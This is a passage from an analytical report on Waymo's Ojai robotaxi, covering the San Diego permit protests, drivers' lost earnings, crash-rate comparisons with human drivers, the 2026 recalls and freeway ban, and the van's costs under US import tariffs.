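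Waymo's reply on February 24 barely addressed these objections. The company pointed out that neither body had found anything missing from its application or wrong with its safety plan. It argued that their objections were about policy, and that the Commission had already rejected a local veto in 2020 because it would create a patchwork of rules.

Staff agreed. The Commission's rules allow protests against an advice letter on six grounds, such as failure to give proper notice, a breach of the law, or a material error in the data. A protest may not rest on a policy objection if the request follows the Commission's existing rules. Staff could decide only whether Waymo's updated plan met those rules, and they found that it did. They referred concerns about safe driving to the DMV, and those about taxis and local control to a separate rulemaking, where the Commission can change its policy for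 the whole industry.

This reading of the rules is hard to fault. If staff could reject a complete application because they sympathised with taxi drivers, they would be making policy that the commissioners had reserved for themselves. The objectors also had some warning, because in 2024 the commissioners had upheld a staff approval of Waymo's Los Angeles expansion after opponents asked them to review it.

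The result still leaves MTS, the transit agency, in an awkward position. Staff told it that road safety was the DMV's responsibility, but the DMV had approved the San Diego expansion in November, a month before the power cut that MTS cited as evidence. The rulemaking may eventually change the policy, but Waymo was carrying passengers in San Diego less than three weeks after the staff decision.

The complaint about blocked tracks was the strongest of the three, because a trolley cannot steer around a stopped taxi and one stranded vehicle can hold up a line full of people. The protest had no formal standing, but staff raised a related concern when they asked Waymo about disruptions in May, which suggests that they took the San Francisco episode seriously. Their question was mainly about the safety of riders and the public, though, and an empty van blocking a trolley may make 200 people late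 for work without endangering anyone.

Both sides have a point about local control. A ride across greater San Diego can pass through several cities, and if each could refuse entry, Waymo might be unable to run a useful service. But a city that lives with the blocked streets can fairly ask for something short of a veto, such as a deadline for clearing trolley tracks or a penalty when Waymo misses it. The claim about taxis may well be correct as a prediction about drivers' incomes, but it is a weaker reason to refuse a permit, since protecting an existing trade from competition usually costs its customers money.

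### What happens to drivers' work?

Waymo had no public service in San Diego in February, so neither protest could be based on experience there. A good test would compare drivers' trips and hourly earnings in cities with many robotaxis and in similar cities without them, before and after the robotaxis arrived. It would also have to track drivers who quit, because if the lowest earners leave, average pay among the rest can hold steady or even rise although drivers as a whole have lost work.

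The size of the effect depends on how many rides Waymo takes over. It provided about 14 million paid rides in 2025, or about 270,000 a week. If a full-time driver completes two trips an hour for 40 hours a week, those rides equalled the work of about 3,400 drivers. A million rides a week would equal the work of 12,500.

These are upper limits on the work that drivers have lost, because some of Waymo's passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, taken a bus or stayed at home, and some are tourists who want to try a driverless car. The losses are also very uneven. Waymo's service began in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles and is still concentrated there, so a driver in San Francisco has far more to worry about than one in Tampa.

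Drivers can lose income well before they lose their jobs. For example, a driver who earns $12 for each 20-minute trip and waits 10 minutes between trips completes two trips an hour and earns $24 before expenses. If robotaxis take enough passengers to stretch the wait to 15 minutes, the driver earns about $20.60 an hour, a cut of 14 percent, even if fares don't change. Fuel, insurance and car payments stay much the same, so take-home pay falls by a larger percentage.

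Robotaxis also create jobs. People have to fit the sensors in Mesa, clean and charge the vans, repair them, answer riders' calls and fetch vehicles that get stuck. Waymo tends to mention such jobs when it enters a new place. In its October plans for Toronto, for example, it promised to invest in "local facilities and jobs" without giving a number.

Outsiders can use Waymo's own figures to estimate only one part of this work, remote assistance. Filling its 70 or so posts day and night takes nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week. That is a small fraction of the driving work involved, but it excludes the depots, which probably employ many more people.

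The new jobs are unlikely to make up for the lost driving work. If Waymo needs about 6,000 vehicles to provide a million rides a week, it would have to employ about two full-time people per vehicle to replace the jobs of 12,500 drivers. But robotaxi companies remove the driver largely so that they can employ fewer people. Some of the new jobs may be better than driving a taxi, with regular hours and no car to pay for. But the fitting-out work is in Arizona and half of the remote assistance is in Asia, so a San Diego taxi driver who loses work to the Ojai would mostly have to look for a new job at the local depot.

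## How safe is it?

Waymo's fleet has a strong safety record on city streets, but very little of it comes from the Ojai. According to Waymo's published safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human at the controls) by the end of June 2026. The Ojai had been driving without a human driver only since February, and Waymo had just over 100 of the vans by late May. Even if 100 vans had each driven 150 miles a day since February 1, they would have covered 2.25 million miles by the end of June, less than 1 percent of the total.

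Waymo does not break down its crash rates by generation of the Driver, because splitting the miles into smaller groups would make the statistics less reliable. The published figures therefore describe the fifth-generation Jaguar I-PACE, and it is unclear how well they apply to the Ojai.

### Finding a fair comparison

A human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo starts with the number of crashes that police recorded in the counties where it operates and divides it by the miles people drove there. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.

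A fair comparison also has to use crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile, because a robotaxi company counts only its own vehicles' miles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, traffic as a whole has had one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100. Across the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the lower number as the benchmark would make a robotaxi look about three-quarters worse than it is.

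Under-reporting is harder to deal with, because Waymo must tell NHTSA about any crash in which someone may have been hurt, while human drivers often don't call the police. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 percent of crashes with injuries, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for them. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74 percent lower than the human rate, rather than 82 percent lower.

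Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for location, because drivers crash more often in dense districts, where robotaxis do much of their driving. For crashes with injuries, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 crashed vehicles per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

### The fleet's record on city streets

Waymo's latest figures compare its crashes up to the end of June with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They include every crash, whoever caused it. The counts below are approximate, calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo gives.

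| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |

Three serious crashes is a small count, and chance could have played a part. But even nine crashes, about the top of the 95 percent range for a count of three, would be 85 percent below the human figure.

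The biggest improvements are at junctions, where Waymo had 15 crashes with injuries against an expected 404, and in crashes involving no other vehicle or road user, where it had 2 against 72. The smallest is in rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, with 88 against 169. This is presumably because good driving does little to stop someone else from hitting the car from behind.

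The percentages have been stable. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the same basic method over the first 56.7 million rider-only miles and sorted the crashes into 11 types. It found 96 percent fewer injury crashes at junctions, the same as in the latest data. Human Progress lists the paper's reductions for crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as 92, 82 and 82 percent, and they are now 93, 86 and 82 percent. The newer data include the older miles, so the results are not independent. But the total distance is now almost five times as large, and a serious decline in safety would have shown up by now.

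The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for under-reporting by removing minor incidents from the robotaxi figures instead of adjusting the human figures. They read companies' reports on 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They discarded about a quarter of the reports, mostly because the incident happened on private property, was not really a crash, or happened while a human was driving. Of the 736 that remained, they judged 159 to be reportable or possibly reportable.

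Sixty-four of those crashes involved a Waymo with no driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower. In the two-vehicle crashes, Waymo cars hit the vehicle in front twice and were hit from behind 13 times. The reduction in crashes ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the rate was 3 percent higher, although the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

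Waymo and IIHS estimate almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 82 and 81 percent, but from very different benchmarks. Waymo puts the rate for human drivers at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and IIHS puts it at 1.49. The gap is widest in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is more than five times as high as the institute's. The correction for under-reporting explains only a small part of that gap, so most of it probably comes from the extra weight Waymo gives to the city's densest districts. With the IIHS figures, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco injury crashes would be about 76 percent instead of 90. The exact percentage for any one city is therefore uncertain, but the overall advantage is large by either method.

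Insurance claims are a third source of evidence, and they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. Di Lillo and colleagues, working with the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, examined liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. They found nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, which were 88 and 92 percent below the rates for human drivers, according to Jang (2026) in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. At human rates, the same mileage would have produced roughly 75 property claims and 25 injury claims. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment.

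All these studies need mileage data, which few robotaxi companies publish. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids the problem by examining what kinds of crashes robotaxis have. ("ADS" stands for automated driving system.) Jang used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort crash reports from every company, then compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of crashes recorded by police. The share of crashes that involved a turn across oncoming traffic was only 23 to 46 percent as large for robotaxis as for human drivers. The share that involved a single vehicle was 19 to 56 percent as large. In the more serious rear-end crashes, robotaxis were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front.

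This method can't show whether robotaxis crash less often, but the pattern fits the results of studies that can. The result for turns is weaker than the one for single-vehicle crashes. The model identified the type of crash correctly only about three-quarters of the time, and Jang had no direct way to check its labels for turns against the federal data. Jang did check the labels for single-vehicle crashes and found that the model's mistakes made the difference look smaller than it was.

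### Objections to the figures

Waymo's own researchers produced much of the evidence, and the company has an interest in the result. Waymo responds that federal rules require it to report the crashes, that scientific journals reviewed the methods, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The IIHS study is a better answer to this concern because its researchers used their own method and found much the same thing.

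Even that study was not fully independent of Waymo. IIHS took the mileage from the company because no national rule requires robotaxi operators to report it. The companies also write the crash descriptions that researchers rely on, and their wording can influence the results. Jang found 26 crashes in which the damaged areas showed that the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle. The AI model, working from the companies' descriptions, classified only seven of them that way. Companies have much less room to interpret injuries and airbag deployments, which is a good reason to use those as the main measures.

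Robotaxis also spend a lot of time empty, so some of their crashes involve a car with no one inside to injure. Teoh and colleagues found no one aboard in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes. Jang estimated that empty vehicles explain about 42 percent of the difference between robotaxis and human drivers in how often a crash injures someone. Empty cars lower Waymo's injury figures, but they can't explain most of the overall gap, because airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in crashes that open an airbag is also 82 percent.

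Quartz (2026) reported that analysts consider the data limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, so the comparison is reasonably fair for the streets where Waymo drives, but it can't support a claim about driving in general. The data include almost no snow, so the figures are a poor guide to how safe an Ojai would be in Denver in January. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, which may make Waymo look worse by comparison, since people crash more often late at night, when robotaxis are often busy.

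The average human driver is a low standard in one respect, because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues argue that it is legitimate to compare robotaxis both with how people actually drive and with how well they could drive. Actual driving is the more relevant standard for a city deciding whether to welcome robotaxis, since the cars will share the road with drunk drivers as well as careful ones. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober, experienced taxi driver should expect a smaller safety advantage than 82 percent.

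Crash statistics also leave out harm that happens without a collision. Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes during the San Francisco power cut, but this did not affect the company's crash rate. According to a reposted Verge article, a Waymo also blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Such delays are probably much rarer than the crashes Waymo avoids, but they can be fatal and are not included in any public dataset.

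There is very good evidence that Waymo's fleet injures fewer people than human drivers would on the same city streets. Data from insurers, police records and federal reports have different weaknesses, but all point to a large reduction in injuries.

### How soon could the Ojai prove itself?

For crashes with injuries, a year of driving would easily show whether the Ojai's record is closer to that of Waymo's existing fleet or that of average human drivers. About 300 vans were in service in August. If each drives 150 miles a day, they would cover about 16.4 million miles in a year. Over that distance, they would have about 11 crashes with injuries at the existing fleet's rate, and about 62 at the rate of average human drivers. Companies give the make and model in their crash reports to NHTSA, so outsiders can count the Ojai's crashes. To calculate a crash rate, they also need its mileage, which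 they don't have but Waymo could publish at any time.

Deaths are so rare that they take much longer. If fatal accidents happen at random, at an average of *r* deaths per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is

e^(−rn)

That chance falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* miles without a death, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

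Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.3 per 100 million miles. To show that the Ojai is no worse than that, Waymo would need

3 ÷ 0.000000013 ≈ 230 million miles

without a single death. Three hundred vans would take 14 years. If Waymo put all 3,200 imported vans on the road, they could do it in about 16 months, which is one reason the size of the fleet matters to the safety argument. A single death along the way, even one caused by another driver, would raise the requirement to about 365 million miles. The national rate is also only a rough target, since it includes freeways and country roads that the Ojai doesn't use.

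Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles covered by the IIHS data, but a clean record over that distance means little. At the human rate in the same areas, a fleet of average drivers would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes over those miles, and would have about a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to publish a separate comparison for deaths.

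Until the Ojai has more miles, the sensible approach is to start with the Jaguar's record and give the van's own record more weight as it grows. Insurers call this credibility weighting. A simplified formula in Jang's paper on insurance pricing gives the weight for a city's own record, and it can be adapted to a new vehicle:

weight = *n*τ² ÷ (*n*τ² + 1)

Here *n* is the number of crashes in the new vehicle's record, and τ measures how much the true risk varies between vehicles. If a new generation's crash rate typically differs from the old one's by about 50 percent, τ is roughly 0.5. We might expect one or two injury crashes by the end of June, which would then give the Ojai's record a weight of about 27 percent. After a year with 11 crashes, the weight would be 73 percent.

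Jang also warns that every software release can change the risk abruptly, whereas human drivers' habits change slowly. The Ojai changes the hardware as well. Still, the van probably shares most of the Jaguar's strengths at junctions and around pedestrians, because those depend heavily on prediction and planning. The best guess, based on the Jaguar's record rather than the Ojai's own, is that the Ojai is also much safer than an average human driver on city streets.

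### Recalls and investigations

A software recall is a US safety recall that a company resolves with new code or a limit on where its cars drive. Waymo owns all its robotaxis, so it can update them without waiting for owners to visit a garage. These recalls concern how the vehicles drive, whereas the four recalls of a single Zeekr van in 2025 mostly concerned airbags and seats.

| Recall | Fault | Does it cover the sixth generation? |
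|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Driving past stopped school buses | No |
| May 2026 | Driving into flooded roads | Yes |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | No |

Of the recalls, the flooded-road one matters most for the Ojai, because its sensors are no better than the Jaguar's at judging water depth.

The school-bus recall did not end that problem. The Jaguar in Austin passed a school bus a month later, after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. Better driving software might not have prevented the human agent's mistake. The NTSB is investigating.

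Later in January, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the child ran out from behind a tall SUV and that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact. If so, braking had removed almost nine-tenths of the car's kinetic energy, which may be why the injuries were minor. But 17 miles an hour may have been too fast beside a school with children about, since a careful driver who can't see past a parked SUV may slow down before anyone appears.

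Teoh and colleagues noted in July that the NTSB had opened an investigation into that crash. The board often takes a year or two to determine a probable cause, so its conclusions on the two January cases may not come until 2027. Neither case involved an Ojai, but both are relevant because the van uses the same remote assistance service and will encounter many children near schools.

### The freeway pauses of 2026

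On April 11 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone, and five more did the same on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the way its cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

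Waymo said the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, a car might move into a closed lane to get away from a vehicle beside it. On June 8, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 fifth-generation systems, nearly the whole Jaguar fleet, and it reported the recall to NHTSA four days later.

Waymo started installing a software fix on June 16, and every driverless car had it by June 29. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter dated June 17, still described the remedy as under development. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistance agents to help a car that had entered a closure.

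Waymo told NHTSA that it began returning to freeways on June 25. On July 29, *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) still described the return as just beginning, so Waymo most likely brought the service back in stages.

The repair did not prevent further incidents. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo met a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police cars slow or hold back all traffic behind them, often to protect people working on the road ahead. The Waymo tried to get past, and a widely shared video shows a California Highway Patrol officer swerving in front of it to slow it down, as Potter described.

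On November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways. The order applies to both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited the workers and equipment inside the freeway closures and the fact that Waymo had already made corrections after May, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported.

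Waymo paused commercial freeway rides everywhere that same day, although California's order did not apply outside the state. The pause affected five of Waymo's 13 operating areas, by Aguilar Prieto's count: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. City-street rides and freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel continued, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The public learned of the order and the pause only on November 17.

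Waymo said nobody was hurt on Route 101 and no car hit anything, and it called the events "largely isolated incidents". The three cars that entered the same closure may well have repeated one mistake, since they run the same software and detected much the same cones. But the shared software also gave the DMV reason to worry, because a fault in it can send every robotaxi that comes along in among the workers, whereas a human driver who misreads a closure usually puts only one car there. Seven cars had driven into a closure in May, and the June update was supposed to have fixed the problem.

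Waymo has often cited its 95 percent reduction in serious crashes when regulators or critics challenge it. That figure is little help here because it compares driving on city streets and excludes near misses, such as a car passing through a construction crew without touching anyone. Near misses at freeway speed can still be good evidence of danger, particularly when they keep happening.

### Was an Ojai involved?

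No Ojai was involved in the spring incidents, and probably none was in November. The June recall covered only fifth-generation systems, which excluded the Ojai. Waymo told NHTSA in the recall that systems outside it could not drive on freeways without a human, so as of early July the Ojai could not have carried riders on a freeway by itself.

The evidence for November is less direct, because ABC News, KQED and Potter don't identify the model of any of the cars. Waymo could have cleared the Ojai for freeways between July and November. San Diego, where the driverless fleet was all Ojais, had no freeway rides, and neither did Las Vegas or Denver. That is only a slight reason to doubt that Waymo had cleared it, because several cities served by Jaguars had none either.

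If the Ojai had not yet driven on freeways with riders, the pause changed little for its passengers. But the DMV restricted Waymo's permits as a whole, so the Ojai can't start driverless freeway service in California until the department lifts the order. The faults Waymo described in June were mainly in what the software recognized and prioritized, and they could carry over to a new vehicle along with the software. The Ojai's absence from that recall is therefore not evidence that it handles freeway construction zones better than a Jaguar.

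The freeway pause was still in force on November 20, according to *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026), and there was no sign by early December that Waymo had resumed the rides. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lets them back on California's freeways. The agency has set no date for a decision.

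## What does an Ojai cost, and why import it despite the tariffs?

A finished Ojai probably costs Waymo somewhat more than $100,000, about two-fifths of it import duty. Waymo has not disclosed what it pays for the van, the sensors or the work of fitting them, so outsiders have to work out the total from customs records, press reports and analysts' estimates, which differ by tens of thousands of dollars for the self-driving hardware.

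### The van and the duty

The best figure for the base vehicle is about $38,000, from a Forbes report on US import declarations that Carscoops relayed in *Google’s Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet*. Carscoops compares it with a sticker price of $39,000 in China, but that is presumably the price of the related Zeekr Mix, since Zeekr makes this van only for Waymo.

The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* gives a much lower customs value, $10,000 to $20,000, on the grounds that Waymo imports stripped-down vehicles. At that value, the duty would be only about a quarter to a half as large. But the same article puts the van's price at $38,000, and the reported declarations agree with that figure.

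Press reports give the tariff as either 102.5 or 127.5 percent. Most of it dates from 2024, when the Biden administration said it would raise the duty on Chinese electric vehicles from 25 to 100 percent, as The Verge's *Waymo’s new robotaxi will feature fewer sensors to help lower costs* (2024) noted. The ordinary American duty on imported cars adds 2.5 percentage points, bringing the total to 102.5 percent. Since April 2025 the United States has also charged 25 percent on imported cars under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national-security grounds. All these rates apply to the declared value, so they add up to 127.5 percent.

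The higher rate, 127.5 percent, is therefore most likely the current one, and the 102.5 percent rate leaves out the 2025 tariff. AutoTechInsight credits Forbes in a report that gives 102.5 percent, while newmobility.news credits Forbes with the 127.5 percent figure, so citing Forbes doesn't settle which rate is current.

A 127.5 percent duty on a $38,000 van is $48,450. The duty on the roughly 2,600 vans that arrived in the first seven months of 2026 would come to about $126 million. The customs records don't list Waymo as the recipient, so Zeekr may formally pay the duty, but it would presumably pass the cost on to Waymo.

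### The $20,000 figure

Many articles put the sixth-generation Driver at under $20,000, which covers only the self-driving hardware. Electrek's *Waymo begins fully autonomous ops with 6th-gen Driver, targets 1M weekly rides* specified in February 2026 that the vehicle costs extra.

Several outlets attribute the number to Waymo, but it does not appear in the company's main announcements. In 2024 Waymo promised a "significantly reduced cost" but declined to say how much lower, according to Brad Ideas' *Waymo's 6th-Generation Robotaxi Is Cheaper*. In February 2026 Waymo again wrote of lower costs without giving a dollar amount.

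The figure had appeared by December 2025, when Electrek's *Waymo shuts down ‘can’t scale’ argument* (2025) gave it as an expectation and named no source. Two months later, Newmobility.news' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026) reported that Waymo said the price had fallen to that level. In May, Electrek's *Waymo starts offering rides in new Ojai robotaxi with 6th-gen Driver* called it a target. By August, Lewinsky's *Waymo Opens Zeekr Ojai Robotaxi to All US Riders*, an article labelled as written using AI, presented it as already achieved. None of these articles shows that Waymo has reached the figure, so it is safest to treat it as a target.

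The related claim that the cost has fallen by more than half is just as unclear, because Electrek credited that cut to the fifth generation in December and to the sixth in February.

Other estimates are higher. Carscoops and CleanTechnica use $25,000, excluding installation, a figure CleanTechnica calls rough. The investor Gary Black estimated $24,000, with $10,000 for sensors and $14,000 for computing, according to Gary Black Tracker (2026).

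Morgan Stanley's estimate is about $85,000, Molla reports in *What Waymo's new van means for Tesla*. A difference that large suggests the bank was counting something else, perhaps installation or the high cost of the first small batches. The estimate could also be out of date, since it was already an earlier one when Molla cited it in January.

Black is also the only source here that gives a figure for fitting-out, which he estimates at $10,000 including shipping. The sum below uses that amount and the $20,000 target for hardware.

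| Part of the cost | Duty at 102.5% | Duty at 127.5% | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base vehicle | $38,000 | $38,000 | Reported from import declarations |
| Import duty | $38,950 | $48,450 | Calculated from reported rates |
| Landed in Los Angeles | $76,950 | $86,450 | |
| Self-driving hardware | $20,000 | $20,000 | Reported target |
| Before fitting-out | $96,950 | $106,450 | |
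| Fitting-out and shipping | $10,000 | $10,000 | One investor's estimate |
| Finished Ojai | $106,950 | $116,450 | |

Published landed prices differ from these by one or two thousand dollars because they assume slightly different base prices for the van. Axios' *Waymo's cheaper robotaxis collide with China crackdown* gives about $78,000, while newmobility.news gives $89,000, based on a $39,000 van.

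Two well-known estimates of the whole robotaxi's cost appear to leave out the duty. Morgan Stanley's $125,000 is roughly the sum of a $38,000 van and $85,000 of hardware. Black's $75,000 covers a $40,000 van, hardware, integration and shipping. Adding the 127.5 percent duty on the van would raise Morgan Stanley's total to over $170,000 and Black's to about $126,000. Black's total with duty is close to Morgan Stanley's without it only by coincidence.

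### Is it half the price of a Jaguar?

Lewinsky writes that a finished Ojai should cost less than half as much as the Jaguar I-PACE robotaxi it replaces. Nobody outside Waymo knows the Jaguar's cost either. In *The First Mass-Produced Robotaxi Is Here*, itcanthink puts it at around $150,000. *Waymo's $50K Robotaxi Saves $6 Billion in Fleet Costs*, by Live in the Future, uses $175,000, with $75,000 for the car and $100,000 for the equipment. Morgan Stanley's itemized figures add up to $195,000 to $205,000.

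An Ojai at $116,000 would cost 77 percent as much as the cheapest of these Jaguars and 58 percent as much as a $200,000 one. It would cost less than half as much only if you use the lower duty, assume Waymo has met its hardware target, exclude fitting-out costs and compare it with the most expensive Jaguar. Those assumptions give a cost of $97,000, just under half of $200,000.

Without the duty, the claim does hold, since the Ojai would cost about $68,000, less than half of even the lowest Jaguar estimate. So the new van and Driver may well have halved Waymo's costs before the duty canceled much of the saving. Even with the duty, the Ojai is probably still cheaper than the Jaguar, unless Morgan Stanley's estimate for the Ojai's hardware and the low Jaguar estimates are both right.

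### What the van adds to the cost of a ride

Waymo can spread the price of a van over tens of thousands of rides. A simple way to calculate the cost of each paid mile is

cost per paid mile = *P* ÷ (365 × *L* × *m*) + *R* ÷ *m*

where *P* is the price of the finished van, *L* is its life in years, *m* is the number of miles it drives each day with a paying passenger, and *R* is what it costs to run for a day.

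In May, Waymo provided more than 500,000 paid rides a week with about 3,700 Jaguars, according to *Waymo’s newest robotaxi is Chinese-made, built to make money* (2026). That is about 19 rides per car per day. Live in the Future cites an estimate of 23 to 25, which may be closer for cars in service all day, since the fleet total includes cars under repair.

Between early February and the end of June, the fleet drove roughly 70 million driverless miles and provided perhaps 9 million paid rides, or about eight miles per ride, including the empty driving between passengers. *Breaking down robotaxi economics*, an older Robohub analysis, assumed that an urban robotaxi would drive 140 miles a day.

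Suppose an Ojai costs $116,000, lasts five years and gives 20 five-mile paid rides a day. If it also drives 60 miles a day empty, it will cover 292,000 miles in that time. That is a long life for a car, though Waymo has said its Jaguars can drive hundreds of thousands more miles.

The running cost is mostly a guess. If electricity, cleaning, repairs, insurance, depot space and remote assistance total $100 a day, the van costs 64 cents per paid mile to buy and $1 per paid mile to run. A five-mile ride would then cost Waymo $8.18, including $3.18 for the vehicle.

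| Change to the assumptions | Cost of a five-mile ride |
|---|---|
| None | $8.18 |
| No import duty (van at $68,000) | $6.86 |
| Hardware at $85,000 instead of $20,000 | $9.96 |
| Van lasts three years instead of five | $10.30 |
| Running costs of $200 a day | $13.18 |
| Half as many paid miles a day | $16.36 |

The cost per paid mile depends most on how many paid miles the van drives, because both its price and its running costs are spread over them. A van that spends half its day waiting for passengers still needs insurance and a place to park. The running-cost estimate has the second-largest effect, and it is the number outsiders know least about.

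This calculation also leaves out interest and most of the company's overheads. Lux Research's *The Economics of Robotaxis* (2022) likewise excluded research and development, marketing and customer support from its cost per mile because they were too hard to estimate. These are large expenses for Waymo, so $8.18 is well below the full cost of a ride.

Live in the Future cites an analyst's estimate of about $18 in revenue per ride. The Next Web puts Waymo's annual revenue at an estimated $350 million, which works out to about $17 a ride at the 400,000 weekly rides Waymo reported in February, but only $13 at May's 500,000. The revenue estimate probably lagged behind the growth in rides, so $17 is a reasonable working figure.

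### Why Waymo pays the duty

Spread over five years, the duty adds about $1.33 to each ride. The taxi driver in the earlier example earned $12 per trip, so even a 127.5 percent tariff costs far less than the labour the van replaces.

Waiting for a cheaper vehicle would also be expensive. A van that takes in $340 a day and costs $100 a day to run makes $240 a day, enough to cover its $48,450 duty in a little under seven months. If dropping the Ojai delayed Waymo's growth by more than seven months, paying the duty would be the better choice.

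A seven-month delay is easy to imagine, since the I-PACE is out of production and the Hyundai is still in testing. Newmobility.news argues that abandoning the Ojai might cost more than the tariffs because Waymo and Zeekr spent years developing it and Waymo engineered its sixth-generation hardware around the van. The money already spent shouldn't affect the decision, since Waymo can't recover it, but the time and money needed to adapt another vehicle should. Waymo designed the Driver to move between vehicles, which reduces both.

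The van's design may also offset some of the duty. If easier cleaning and repairs cut the assumed $100 a day by a quarter, they would save $1.25 a ride, almost as much as the duty adds. Waymo has not published the maintenance figures needed to check this.

All of this depends on Waymo having passengers for the extra vans. In August about 2,900 of the imported Ojais were not yet in service, and the duty on them would have been around $140 million. Vans parked in Arizona earn nothing, so a company concerned only with this year's costs would have imported them more slowly. People in the industry had expected the tariffs to limit Waymo to about 1,000 vans, according to 凤凰网's *关税高达127.5%也划算！谷歌Waymo自动驾驶公司已买3200辆中国汽车* (2026). Importing more than three times that number makes more sense if Waymo expected to need them soon, or feared it would be unable to import them later.

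### Tesla and Baidu are cheaper

Morgan Stanley estimates that Tesla's current robotaxi costs about $36,000 and expects the Cybercab, a two-seater designed for driverless service, to cost $25,000. If a Cybercab lasted as long as an Ojai and carried as many passengers, the vehicle would cost 68 cents per five-mile ride, $2.50 less than an Ojai.

That saving disappears if the car needs a human supervisor. At 20 rides a day, a supervisor paid $20 an hour for 16 hours would add $16 to the cost of each ride. In May, Electrek counted roughly 25 unsupervised Tesla robotaxis across three Texas cities, while Waymo had more than 3,000 driverless vehicles. Elon Musk had predicted 500 Tesla robotaxis in Austin by the end of 2025, but InsideEVs reported that an independent tracker later counted 44 active there. Tesla began making Cybercabs in small numbers in April 2026, and in mid-June Molla wrote that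 they were piling up without carrying passengers.

Tesla's fares are lower too. In Electrek's February article, Tesla charged $1.99 a kilometre and Waymo $5.72, though Tesla's customers waited three to five times as long. At that rate, $17 would buy a Waymo ride of less than two miles, so the figures are probably for short city trips, which are expensive per kilometre.

Baidu, the Chinese internet company, is a more serious comparison because it already runs a large driverless service. In 2022 it presented its RT6 robotaxi at a price of 250,000 yuan, then about $37,000, including the self-driving equipment. At that price, a complete RT6 would cost about as much as an Ojai before Waymo adds any sensors. The figure comes from Baidu and is several years old, but it suggests how cheap a robotaxi can be when a company builds and uses it in China.

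BCG's *Here at Last the Evolution of the Robotaxi* lists Chongqing and Shenzhen among the cities where Baidu operates. Electrek usually describes Waymo as far ahead of its competitors, but named Baidu as the one possible exception. American tariffs protect Waymo from Baidu at home, but they would not help it in London or Tokyo.

### Losses and funding

Alphabet combines Waymo's results with those of other ventures in a segment called Other Bets, as Live in the Future points out, so Waymo's own losses are not public. Other Bets lost $7.51 billion in 2025, up from $4.44 billion in 2024, according to Parameter's *Waymo deploys next-gen robotaxis as company targets one million weekly rides*.

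Live in the Future puts the group's losses at $3.6 billion a quarter. That can't have been typical of 2025, because four such quarters would total almost twice the year's loss.

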